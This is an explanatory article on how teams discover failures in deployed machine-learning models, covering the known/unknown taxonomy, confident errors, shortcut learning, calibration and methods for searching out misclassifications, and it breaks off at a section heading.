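# Known and unknown failures in deployed machine learning: how teams discover them and what stays hidden

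## Known and unknown failures: the categories and what they mean for a trained model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. To make a model that distinguishes healthy lungs from diseased ones, engineers run a training procedure over many labelled images instead of writing rules. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Because nobody writes down how the finished model reaches an answer, nobody can inspect it and list the situations in which it will be wrong. A team that deploys the model learns about its failures gradually, from tests before release and later from complaints or accidents.

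A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong, such as misreading most X-rays from a certain machine, as opposed to a single misread X-ray. Teams can sort failure modes by what they know about them. A known known is a failure mode that the team has listed and measured. A known unknown is one that the team has listed but whose frequency, cause or severity it does not know. An unknown unknown is one that the team has not thought of. An unknown known is one that someone in or near the team has noticed, or could infer, but that the team does not act on.

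### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary of knowns and unknowns comes from defense contractors who had to price weapons that did not exist yet. In the 1960s the Pentagon pressed them to sign fixed-price agreements, and costs repeatedly overran. *Adapting to Flexible Response*, the OSD Historical Office's official history of the Pentagon in this period, recounts the explanation contractors gave in a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association. Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, who took part in the study, argued that a contractor faced two kinds of technical unknowns. The contractor was aware of some, expected to solve them, and could estimate their cost fairly precisely. Nobody could estimate the cost of the others, which Drake called "unanticipated unknowns". On the C-5A transport aircraft, for instance, engineers had to develop beryllium brakes after the standard ones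 proved inadequate.

In the same year, Lieutenant General William B. Bunker used the words in their present form when he divided the technical problems of complex weapons into "the known unknowns, and the unknown unknowns". Lighter (2011) traced the phrase to a 1969 Senate hearing in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. People were already shortening it to "unk-unk" by then. He also mentions a possible use from 1950 that he could not confirm.

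Careful development did not eliminate the second kind. The OSD Historical Office quotes a December 1966 Defense Department memorandum complaining that some problems appeared only when a system entered service. The department had spent about $2 billion developing and producing three ship-to-air missiles, then another $350 million correcting faults in those already installed.

The terms became famous on 12 February 2002, when a journalist told Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, that reports showed no direct link between Iraq's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered with three categories: known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In his memoir *Known and Unknown*, he traces the idea to the late 1990s, when he sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats and heard a variant of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA.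 Members of the commission worried that when some intelligence briefers had no information about an activity, they inferred that it was not happening. Teams make the same mistake when they treat a deployed model's clean record as proof that it is safe.

The philosopher Slavoj Žižek added the fourth category in 2004, in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture*, which discussed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Red Cross had repeatedly reported abuses in Iraqi military prisons to the Pentagon, and officials ignored the reports until the press published the story. Žižek had in mind the Freudian unconscious, the beliefs a society disavows. Risk work uses the term more narrowly, for information that an organisation has received but not acted on.

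The fourth term, unknown knowns, has the least settled meaning, so readers need the writer's definition to understand it. In a 2013 documentary, Rumsfeld first defined unknown knowns as things people think they know but do not, then later as things people know without realizing it. *The Rumsfeld Matrix for AI Reliability and Alignment Challenges*, a blog post by vyraun, uses the term for failures that everybody has seen but nobody can yet model or avoid. Under the definitions above, those would be known unknowns at worst.

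### Whose knowledge: the team's or the model's

A larger confusion is over whose knowledge the terms describe. In engineering and risk management, they describe what people know. A 2002 textbook passage by Alexander Kossiakoff, quoted in the entry *unk-unk* by the radio programme A Way with Words, separates the problem areas that engineers identify at the start of a project from those they discover during development. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) defines a known unknown in software as an event that the designers foresaw in approximate form and wrote code for, such as an extra car joining a robot race after the start. An unknown unknown is an event they did not expect and have no code for. Neither definition covers events that the designers foresaw but wrote no code for, and deployed systems have many of these.

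Much machine-learning research classes a failure as known or unknown by the model's own confidence. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, typically returns a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call an error a known unknown if the score was low and an unknown unknown if it was high. In their example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in those pictures, so the model may learn to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. If so, it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

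This usage has a practical motive. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, describe the common remedy for doubtful cases, which is to ask a person. If the score for "cat" is low, someone checks the photo; if it is high, nobody looks. Confident errors therefore pass straight through the procedure that catches the doubtful ones. (Why trained models produce such errors at all is a separate subject.)

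But the model-relative category depends partly on what the system's designer chooses. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' formal version, the designer picks a confidence threshold and a class in which mistakes are harmful. The unknown unknowns are the items that the model wrongly put in that class with confidence above the threshold. If the designer lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, more errors count as unknown unknowns, even though nobody's knowledge of the failures has changed.

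A failure can be known in either sense while remaining unknown in the other. In the white dog example, once an engineer has found that the training pictures include no white dogs, the team can write the failure down, estimate how many white dogs its users will photograph, and warn them. The failure is now a known failure mode for the team, but the model still labels white dogs as cats with high confidence, so they remain unknown unknowns in the machine-learning sense until someone retrains it. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) describes a similar case in practice. It studied models that predict which students will succeed in online courses, found many predictions that were highly confident and wrong, and reports that telling instructors about these cases had a positive effect. It recommends that whoever delivers such a model also deliver evidence about its confident errors.

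The reverse can also happen. Suppose the same cat-and-dog model gives scores barely above one half to every photo taken through a wire fence, and gets many of them wrong. The low scores make these errors known unknowns in the machine-learning sense. But the surrounding software keeps only the likelier label and discards the score, so no one sees that the model was uncertain. Since no one on the team has ever thought about fences either, the problem is an unknown unknown to them.

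The two senses of "unknown unknown" have been mixed since at least the 2011 paper *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. *Beat the Machine* opens with Rumsfeld's words and the example of a web filter whose builders may not have considered some kind of hate speech. In its experiment, however, workers' pay depended on how confident the model was in its mistake, not on whether anyone had thought of that kind of mistake. The two often coincide, because a confident error triggers no alarm and so the team tends to miss it. They are still different properties, so it is clearer to call the model's case a "confident error" and keep "unknown unknown" for what the team has not thought of.

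### An invented example: a model that reads chest X-rays

In a hypothetical case, a hospital introduces a model that reads chest X-rays and moves those with signs of a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologists' queue. If the model misses a collapsed lung, the X-ray keeps its normal place in the queue, and radiologists may not read it until morning.

Before launch, the team ran the model on 4,000 stored films, and it missed 32 of the 400 that showed a collapsed lung. That 8% miss rate is a known known, though it is less certain than Rumsfeld's description of known knowns as facts people know "with certainty" implies. With a sample of 400 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 11%.

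The emergency ward has just bought a portable scanner, and none of the stored films came from that type of scanner. The launch document lists the scanner as untested, so the model's performance on its films is a known unknown.

The team also decided to keep films of patients lying down away from the model, because in that position the escaped air collects at the front of the chest and shows poorly. The software identifies these films by reading a "position" field in each file. The radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, know that on busy nights they leave the field at its default value, "upright". This is an unknown known, because nobody on the team asked the radiographers about the field and they had no reason to bring it up.

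Lastly, in the fourth month the supplier of the hospital's imaging software will send out an update that trims the upper edge of each film before the model receives it. In an upright patient, a small collapsed lung shows mainly at the top. At launch, nobody on the team has imagined this failure. Only an invented case can be listed here in advance, because a failure that a real team could write down would already belong to another category.

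A year later the same four failures stand like this:

| Failure | At launch | After a year | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed collapsed lungs on ordinary upright films | Known known (8%) | Known unknown | The team retrained the model in month nine and has not repeated the measurement |
| Portable scanner | Known unknown | Known known (15%) | The team checked 60 collapsed-lung films from the scanner; the model missed 9 |
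| Lying-down films marked "upright" | Unknown known | Known unknown | A radiographer mentioned the habit at a training session; nobody has yet counted the films |
| Software update that trims the films | Unknown unknown | Unknown known | An engineer found the fault, and later left |

The failure in the last row changed category the most. In month six a radiologist noticed that the model had missed two obvious cases near the top of the lung. An engineer traced them to the update, counted the affected films, restored the full image and added a check that compares each film's height before and after processing. For some months the failure was a known known. Then the engineer took another job, and in month eleven her successor deleted the check while tidying the code, because no one remembered what it was for. The engineer's explanation is still in a closed support ticket, but if another update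 trims the films, the failure will surprise the team.

So failures move between the categories in both directions, because a team's knowledge of a failure always concerns a particular model working on a particular flow of inputs, and particular people hold that knowledge. Retraining can change a model's behaviour on cases nobody meant to change, which is why the 8% in the first row now describes a version that no longer runs. New users bring inputs the team never tested. If a children's clinic starts sending films in month ten to a model that has only processed adult chests, the number of unknown unknowns grows even though the software hasn't changed. When staff leave, the team loses the reasons for a safeguard, which then looks pointless.

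An entry can also be wrong from the first day. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, makes this point about measurements thought to be under control. Astronomers often estimate the distances of galaxies from their colours and calibrate the method on a smaller sample whose distances they know precisely. If that sample contains too many bright, nearby galaxies, the calibration introduces a bias that may go unnoticed. The astronomers know that the method is approximate but misjudge the size of its error. The hospital's 8% could be wrong in the same way. If its 4,000 stored films came mostly from the day shift, the range of 6% to 11% accounts for chance variation in which films were sampled, but not for differences between the day and night shifts.

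The line between unknown unknowns and unknown knowns is also vague. The imaging supplier knew all along that its update trimmed the films. As David Barnhart remarked in a mailing-list exchange that included Lighter, what is unknown to one group may be known to another. Whether the trimming began as an unknown unknown or an unknown known depends on whether the supplier counts as "near" the team, and no definition settles that. In practice, the difference is whether the team could have found the trimming just by calling the supplier.

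### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose that a failure has probability *p* of occurring at each use. One use passes without it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent uses all pass without it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 uses, a team has about a 37% chance of not seeing it in the first 10,000 uses. After 30,000 uses, the chance of not having seen it falls to 5%.

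The hate-speech filter in *Beat the Machine* is a realistic example of the formula. Attenberg and colleagues put hate speech at under 0.1% of web pages and assume the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. About one in every 20,000 pages is then a hateful page that the classifier labels harmless. A reviewer who reads 20,000 random pages should expect to find one such miss, and has a 37% chance of finding none.

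Turning the question around gives the "rule of three". After *n* uses without a failure, how large could *p* still be? The usual convention is to look for the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

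*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model has been used *n* times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation is good even when *n* is small. At *n* = 100, it gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a team needs about three million uses without a failure.

The bound means that if the failure rate were above 3/*n*, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. It does not mean that the rate is zero or probably close to 3/*n*. The bound applies to one type of failure that the team named beforehand, or to all types together if no failure of any kind has occurred. Real systems usually have many rare failure modes. If a model has 100 of them, each with a rate of one in 10,000, then after 10,000 uses the team will on average have seen 63 and missed 37. It will also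 have seen about 100 individual failures, and may well feel that it knows the system. Statisticians can use the failures already seen to estimate what remains hidden, but their methods require assumptions too.

Even for a single failure the arithmetic rests on three assumptions, and deployment strains each of them.

The rule of three requires the uses to be independent. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 films come from 100 sessions of 100 films each, and each failure spoils a whole session because someone set up the machine wrongly. The record then holds 100 independent trials instead of 10,000. If one session in 10,000 goes wrong, the chance of having seen no failures is 99%. With *n* = 100, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the failure rate.

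The bound also holds only while conditions stay the same. Thirty thousand clean films from before the imaging update give no bound on the failure rate after it. The same is true of films from before the model was retrained or the children's clinic joined. Strictly, each such change resets *n* to zero for any failure it could affect. Teams seldom count this way, partly because they do not hear of every change.

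Finally, the simple rule holds only if someone notices every failure. If people notice only a fraction *r* of failures, the chance of an apparently clean record rises to (1 − *rp*)ⁿ and the bound loosens to 3/(*rn*). With one failure in ten noticed, 30,000 uses without a reported problem support a bound of one in 1,000, ten times weaker than the simple rule gives. The value of *r* depends heavily on the task. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, which the customer eventually complains about, with a hateful page that a filter passed as harmless, which the firm usually never finds out about. In the second case *r* is close to zero, so the formula gives hardly any bound, however long the filter runs.

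## Why trained models make errors they do not signal

Failures are hardest to notice when a model gives wrong answers with the same high confidence as right ones and has passed all its tests. Training can produce such a model even when the code has no bugs. The white dog from the previous section is a simple example.

### How a white dog becomes a confident "cat"

In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, every dog in the training pictures is black and no cat is, so colour always distinguishes them. Nose shape is less reliable because some animals face away from the camera. Training therefore gives the most weight (how much a feature counts) to colour. Once colour has removed nearly all the errors, few remain for the other features to correct.

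The model's confidence comes from the same weights as its answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives an animal 5 points towards "cat" if its coat is not black and −5 if it is, then adds 1 point for a cat's nose or subtracts 1 for a dog's. It converts the total *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A white cat gets 6 points, or 99.8%. A white dog gets 4 points, so the model classifies it as a cat with 98% confidence. The score measures how far a picture lies on the "cat" side of the learned rule, and nothing in the formula measures whether the training pictures included anything similar.

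Teams usually check a model on a held-out test set, which they pick at random from their data and keep out of training. If the data has no white dogs, the test set has none either. A model that uses only colour gets every test picture right, and so does one that uses noses and whiskers, so the team cannot tell from the score which rule the model learned. A larger test set from the same data would not help, because the number of trials with white dogs, which is the n in the rule of three, would still be zero.

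In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect with a small neural network, the layered kind of model behind most image and language systems. They trained it to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons swapped corners, because it had learned location. Shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

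### Distribution shift

If users photograph white dogs, there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Shifts that people barely notice can reduce accuracy substantially. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports how two image classifiers performed on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. ResNet-50, a 2016 design, labelled 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly but only 26% of ObjectNet's. BiT, a larger model trained on far more data, scored 86% and 52%.

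ObjectNet covers only 113 of the ordinary test's classes, and these seem harder than average, which may explain part of each drop. Both models are also old. Even so, BiT's smaller drop shows that more data and a larger model helped but did not close the gap. Some systems also begin to fail while their inputs look unchanged, which is a problem for monitoring.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions. Telling dogs from cats by colour is an example. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises earlier findings that networks tend to learn the easiest features that are enough to classify the training data correctly.

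Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray. Suppose 30% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and 2% of another's do. A model that identifies the hospital can then separate high-risk X-rays from low-risk ones fairly well without using any information from the lungs.

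Sometimes the shortcut contains real medical information. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks record a doctor's judgement, so using them improves the test score. But a hospital that wants help with diagnosis will give the model pictures of unmarked skin.

Engineers can look for shortcuts by highlighting the pixels that most affected an answer. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a kitchen that a model labelled a conference room. The highlighted areas were a chair and the ceiling, and the model had missed the oven, microwave, counter and sink. This method helps explain an error only after the team has found the misclassified picture. Collecting more data doesn't reliably remove shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain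 many of them, because they reflect real regularities, such as the fact that most cows stand on grass.

### Underspecification

Training on the inked pictures favors using the ink in every model, because it improves the score. In other cases, several rules score equally well, and an arbitrary detail of training determines which one the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

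They illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. At first almost everyone can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people *I* grows according to

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/*D*) *I*,

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is how many days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/*D*. If this is 0.2 per day, then β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 fits the counts, and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 fits them equally well. Under the standard equations, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 4.5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the initial guess for *D* determined which forecast came out.

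Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, which makes far more such ties possible. The same researchers trained ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, where accuracy averaged only 20%.

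The seed explains almost none of the drop on ObjectNet, where all fifty models did about equally badly. However, pairs of these models gave different labels to an average of 51% of ObjectNet's pictures, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones. Many of these disagreements were between two wrong labels, but they still show that models with nearly equal scores can process unfamiliar pictures differently. A team that retrains on the same data with the same code may therefore replace one set of failure modes with another without changing the test score.

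Engineers can train several copies of a model and use disagreement between them as a warning. Averaging the copies' outputs tends to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but only if the copies have learned different rules. If they all learned to identify cats by white fur, they will all classify a white dog as a cat.

### Subgroups hidden inside an average

Some failures occur within the test set, but average accuracy hides them. If a model is right on 40% of a group that makes up 5% of the inputs and on 98% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 95%. Reporting accuracy separately for each group can reveal such failures, but the estimates are imprecise for small groups.

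D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy within some skin types varied more from model to model than overall accuracy did, so some of the ten would have looked less fair than others. The evidence for a real difference is weak, and the researchers call the finding exploratory. Only one of the four skin types they tested, type IV, varied more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.03), and with four tests there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that strong by luck. The test set had only 109 pictures of type V, one of the darker skin types, so a measured accuracy of 70% for that group would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

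A team also can't report on a group that its data do not record. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* gives an invented example of a model that predicts who will pass a mathematics course. Most past students already knew much of the material, so those who spent little time on the course videos usually passed. A new student spends little time on them because he is struggling. The model confidently predicts that he will pass, so the instructors leave him alone, and he fails. The records don't include prior knowledge, so nobody can separate students like him from the rest.

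### Data shaped by past decisions

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in the United States in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

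The pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would send asthmatics home, without the treatment that had kept their risk low. The model estimates

P(death | asthma, the care such patients usually received),

whereas the hospital needs

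P(death | asthma, treatment at home).

A held-out test set cannot reveal the problem, because asthmatics in the test set received the same intensive care as those in the training set. Caruana (2022) noted in a later talk that predicting low risk for asthmatics makes a model more accurate on the test set. He thought such a model was good for a health insurer but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments.

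The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived in 86% of comparisons, against 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method with one visible weight per feature. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could change that weight directly.

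Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on records of 14,199 of these patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause. They could inspect its patterns one by one because it had only 56 components, whereas an image classifier has millions of weights and no comparable list to inspect.

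### What calibration does and does not guarantee

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. As Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put it, answers with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort *n* answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weight the gaps by the number of answers *n*_b in the bin:

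ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b/*n*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, because on average one in every hundred of its answers at 99% confidence is wrong. More importantly, calibration is an average over many inputs, so a calibrated model's errors can still cluster in one group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 are right, so its calibration error is zero. It could have been right on 855 of 900 ordinary cases but only 45 of 100 cases from an unusual group.

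The model that recognises hospitals could be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything about lungs. If 30% of films from the first hospital and 2% from the second show pneumonia, the model can assign every film its hospital's rate and be right on average. Those probabilities may be badly wrong at a third hospital. Calibration failed to carry over in a study by D'Amour and colleagues, which compared two models for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that differed only in random seed. The models' calibration was nearly identical on images from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different on a fifth type absent from that data.

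The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that modern neural networks are still miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence, and lists ways to adjust the scores after training. One way, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number that engineers fit on held-out data. It would not fix the model's overconfidence about the white dog, because the colour rule is right on every held-out picture and engineers would see no reason to lower the confidence.

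### Calibration of language models

A language model can state its confidence in words when a user asks. Michael and colleagues tested how far these statements can be trusted in 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

Averages can hide both overconfidence and underconfidence. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, while the true figure from life tables was 10%. For twenty years, they stated 81%, and the true figure was 92%. Their confidence changed too little with difficulty, so they were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a much lower average calibration error on this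 test than ordinary chat models (0.04 against 0.15).

Newer models can do well, but the results are uneven. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the single human tester's 0.105.

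Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so this alone does not prove that they were badly calibrated. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. But a calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, scored 0.367. It was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Because calibration can differ this much between tasks, a team needs to measure it on the kind of task it uses the model for.

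Even a strong recent model still has difficulty predicting whether it will succeed at hard, open-ended work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems that passed an audit, the model gave itself a 62% chance of success on average, but it solved only nine (10%). The selection probably exaggerates the overconfidence, since a list of problems with high forecasts will include many whose forecasts were too high. A mathematician could still use the forecasts to decide what to try first, because a problem the model solved had received a higher forecast than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time.

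## Searching for confident errors with people and algorithms

Confident errors trigger no alarm, so a team has to look for them among outputs that seem fine. Someone must label each of those outputs by hand, and no team can label them all. Researchers have tried using paid workers, algorithms and, more recently, language models to choose which ones to check.

### Why the usual checks miss confident errors

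The simplest method is to check outputs at random. With the hate-speech filter that Attenberg and colleagues describe, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 false alarms, to find each hateful page that the filter missed. At a minute a page, this takes about eight weeks of full-time work, and a reliable judgement often needs more than one reader per page.

Rare kinds of hate speech are even harder to find. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves as a real case. If it made up 1% of hate speech and the filter missed all of it, a reviewer would find one such page in every 100,000.

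Many teams instead use active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples to label. Most of these methods pick the examples on which the model is least certain. This works well for improving a model, because borderline examples show where the boundary between two classes should be, but it leaves confident errors until last. If a model classifies a white dog as a cat with 98% confidence, it will be less confident about thousands of other pictures, and the labelling budget will probably run out before anyone checks the picture of the dog.

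### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to look for pages that the filter would misclassify, in a system they called Beat the Machine. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, and up to 50 cents for each page that the filter got wrong. Other people trusted by the researchers judged what each page contained.

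The first version worked badly because the judgements took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers could not tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then made the filter classify each page on the spot and offered a provisional bonus, which became permanent once the judges agreed. But this version also rewarded workers for finding harmless pages that the filter flags, which are much easier to find than hateful pages that it passes, so workers sent in false alarms. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the filter had misclassified them.

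To fix this, the researchers split the task in two. One task was to find only offensive pages that the filter classified as harmless, and the other was to find only harmless pages that it classified as offensive. In the first task, the software could immediately reject any page that the filter clearly marked as hateful.

The researchers also changed the bonus to rise with the filter's confidence in its wrong answer. Workers earned the full 50 cents for an error at close to 100% confidence and proportionally less for one at 75%. They also received a small bonus for some pages that the filter classified correctly but with little confidence.

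The researchers tested this final version on two filters, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with a standard quality check, which divides the confidence scale into equal bands and draws the same number of random pages from each. This stratified sample contains more errors than a plain random one because it includes more low-confidence pages.

For adult content, the filter was wrong on 16% of the stratified sample and on more than 25% of the workers' submissions. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were severe, meaning the filter called an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the stratified sample were near misses.

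These percentages are not directly comparable, because the stratified figure counts every page a reviewer inspected, while the workers' figure counts only the pages they chose to submit after seeing the filter's answer. A worker who looked at 50 pages and submitted two would add only two to the total. The comparison does not show that workers find more errors per hour or per dollar. The 27% also does not measure how often the filter fails in use, because the submissions were not a random sample. The experiment does show that untrained people with a reason to look could find pages that the filter passed with complete confidence, and that a routine check found few such pages.

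Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers' finds were isolated oddities. They trained a new model to sort the finds into false alarms and misses, and it did well on finds it had not seen in training. This suggests that the errors followed patterns, as failure modes do. The same model did poorly on errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds, so the two searches had reached different kinds of page. Some of the pattern may come from the workers' habits, though, since someone who has just earned 50 cents for one page has a good reason to look for another like it.

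CATS4ML, a public contest in 2020, applied the idea to photographs. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes how participants searched Open Images, a large public collection, for pictures that image classifiers labelled wrongly. The organisers wanted pictures with the natural ambiguity of real scenes, which test sets tend to leave out. Aroyo and Paritosh contrast searches by people with generative networks, which produce images that fool a classifier. Real photographs have an advantage for a team about to deploy a model, because users might upload similar ones.

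### Treating the search as a gambling problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a method in which an algorithm chooses the inputs that people check. It starts with a pool of unlabelled inputs and keeps those that the model assigned, with confidence above 0.65, to a class where mistakes are serious. The algorithm then selects one input at a time, and a person supplies its true label, until the budget runs out. The method needs only the model's outputs, its confidence scores and some features of each input, so a hospital without access to the training data could use it on a model it had bought.

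Each query at step *t* earns a utility of

*u*(*x*_t) = 1[true label ≠ *c*] − γ · cost(*x*_t).

Here *c* is the costly class, and the first term is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. The labelling cost lies between 0 and 1 and is weighted by γ. In the experiments, γ was 0.2 and every image had a labelling cost of 1, so the score was 0.8 for an image the model had confidently misclassified and −0.2 for one it had classified correctly. For text, the labelling cost rose with length.

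The algorithm first partitions the confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence scores. Each group has a short description in terms of features, so a person can understand what it contains. Some groups will contain many errors and others almost none, but nobody knows which at the start.

This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that may pay better. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat each group as an arm. The algorithm draws one item from every group, and from then on it picks the group with the highest value of

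*ū*_i + √(2 ln *N* / *N*_i),

where *ū*_i is the average utility from group *i* so far, *N*_i is the number of queries in that group, and *N* is the total number of queries. The second term is large for groups that the search has barely tried. Suppose that after 60 queries, group A has had 20 with an average utility of 0.3, and group B has had 4 with an average of 0.2. A scores 0.3 + 0.64 = 0.94 and B scores 0.2 + 1.43 = 1.63, so the algorithm tries B next.

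Unlike a slot machine, a group runs out. Each labelled item leaves the pool, and after the search has found most of the white dogs in a group, the group's early successes say little about what remains. The algorithm therefore discounts old results. It multiplies each one by

(items left in the group now) / (items left in the group then).

If a group had 90 pictures left when a result came in and has 45 now, the result counts half. If the search has not queried the group since then, the result keeps its full weight. The query counts *N*_i and *N* in the formula are sums of these weights.

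Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Two contained 10,000 short texts each, one for telling positive from negative opinions about films and the other for telling subjective from objective sentences. The researchers removed subgroups from the training data in both. The third had 50,000 Amazon reviews, and the model learned from reviews of electronics and then judged reviews of books. The fourth had 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, and the training data included only black dogs and only cats that were not black. The budget covered 20% of the confident predictions.

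The researchers measured regret, the gap between the algorithm's utility and the utility of always choosing the best group. Given the same groups, the algorithm had the lowest regret of the bandit algorithms on three of the four sets, while a standard discounted bandit did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The full method also beat random checking, checking the least certain cases, and two methods that looked for inputs unlike the training data, even though it had no access to that data and those two did. On the pictures, it used few queries on white cats, which had appeared in the training data, and many on white chihuahuas until none were left.

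The method assumes that errors cluster instead of occurring at random and that the available features can describe the clusters. If either assumption fails, the errors already found don't help locate others, and the algorithm does no better than a blind search. In three of the four tests, the first assumption was likely to hold because the researchers had created the errors by removing whole subgroups. The Amazon test is closer to what a team would face in practice.

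The algorithm can also find only errors that are already in the pool, a limit that matters more for failures nobody has thought of. If a team's pool has no white dogs, the algorithm won't find one regardless of the order in which items are checked, whereas a Beat the Machine worker could look for one elsewhere. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two approaches by approximating the model's confident predictions with readable rules and challenging workers to contradict them. Most people who read the rule "if the coat is not black, it is a cat" would probably think of a white dog within seconds.

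### What should count as a find

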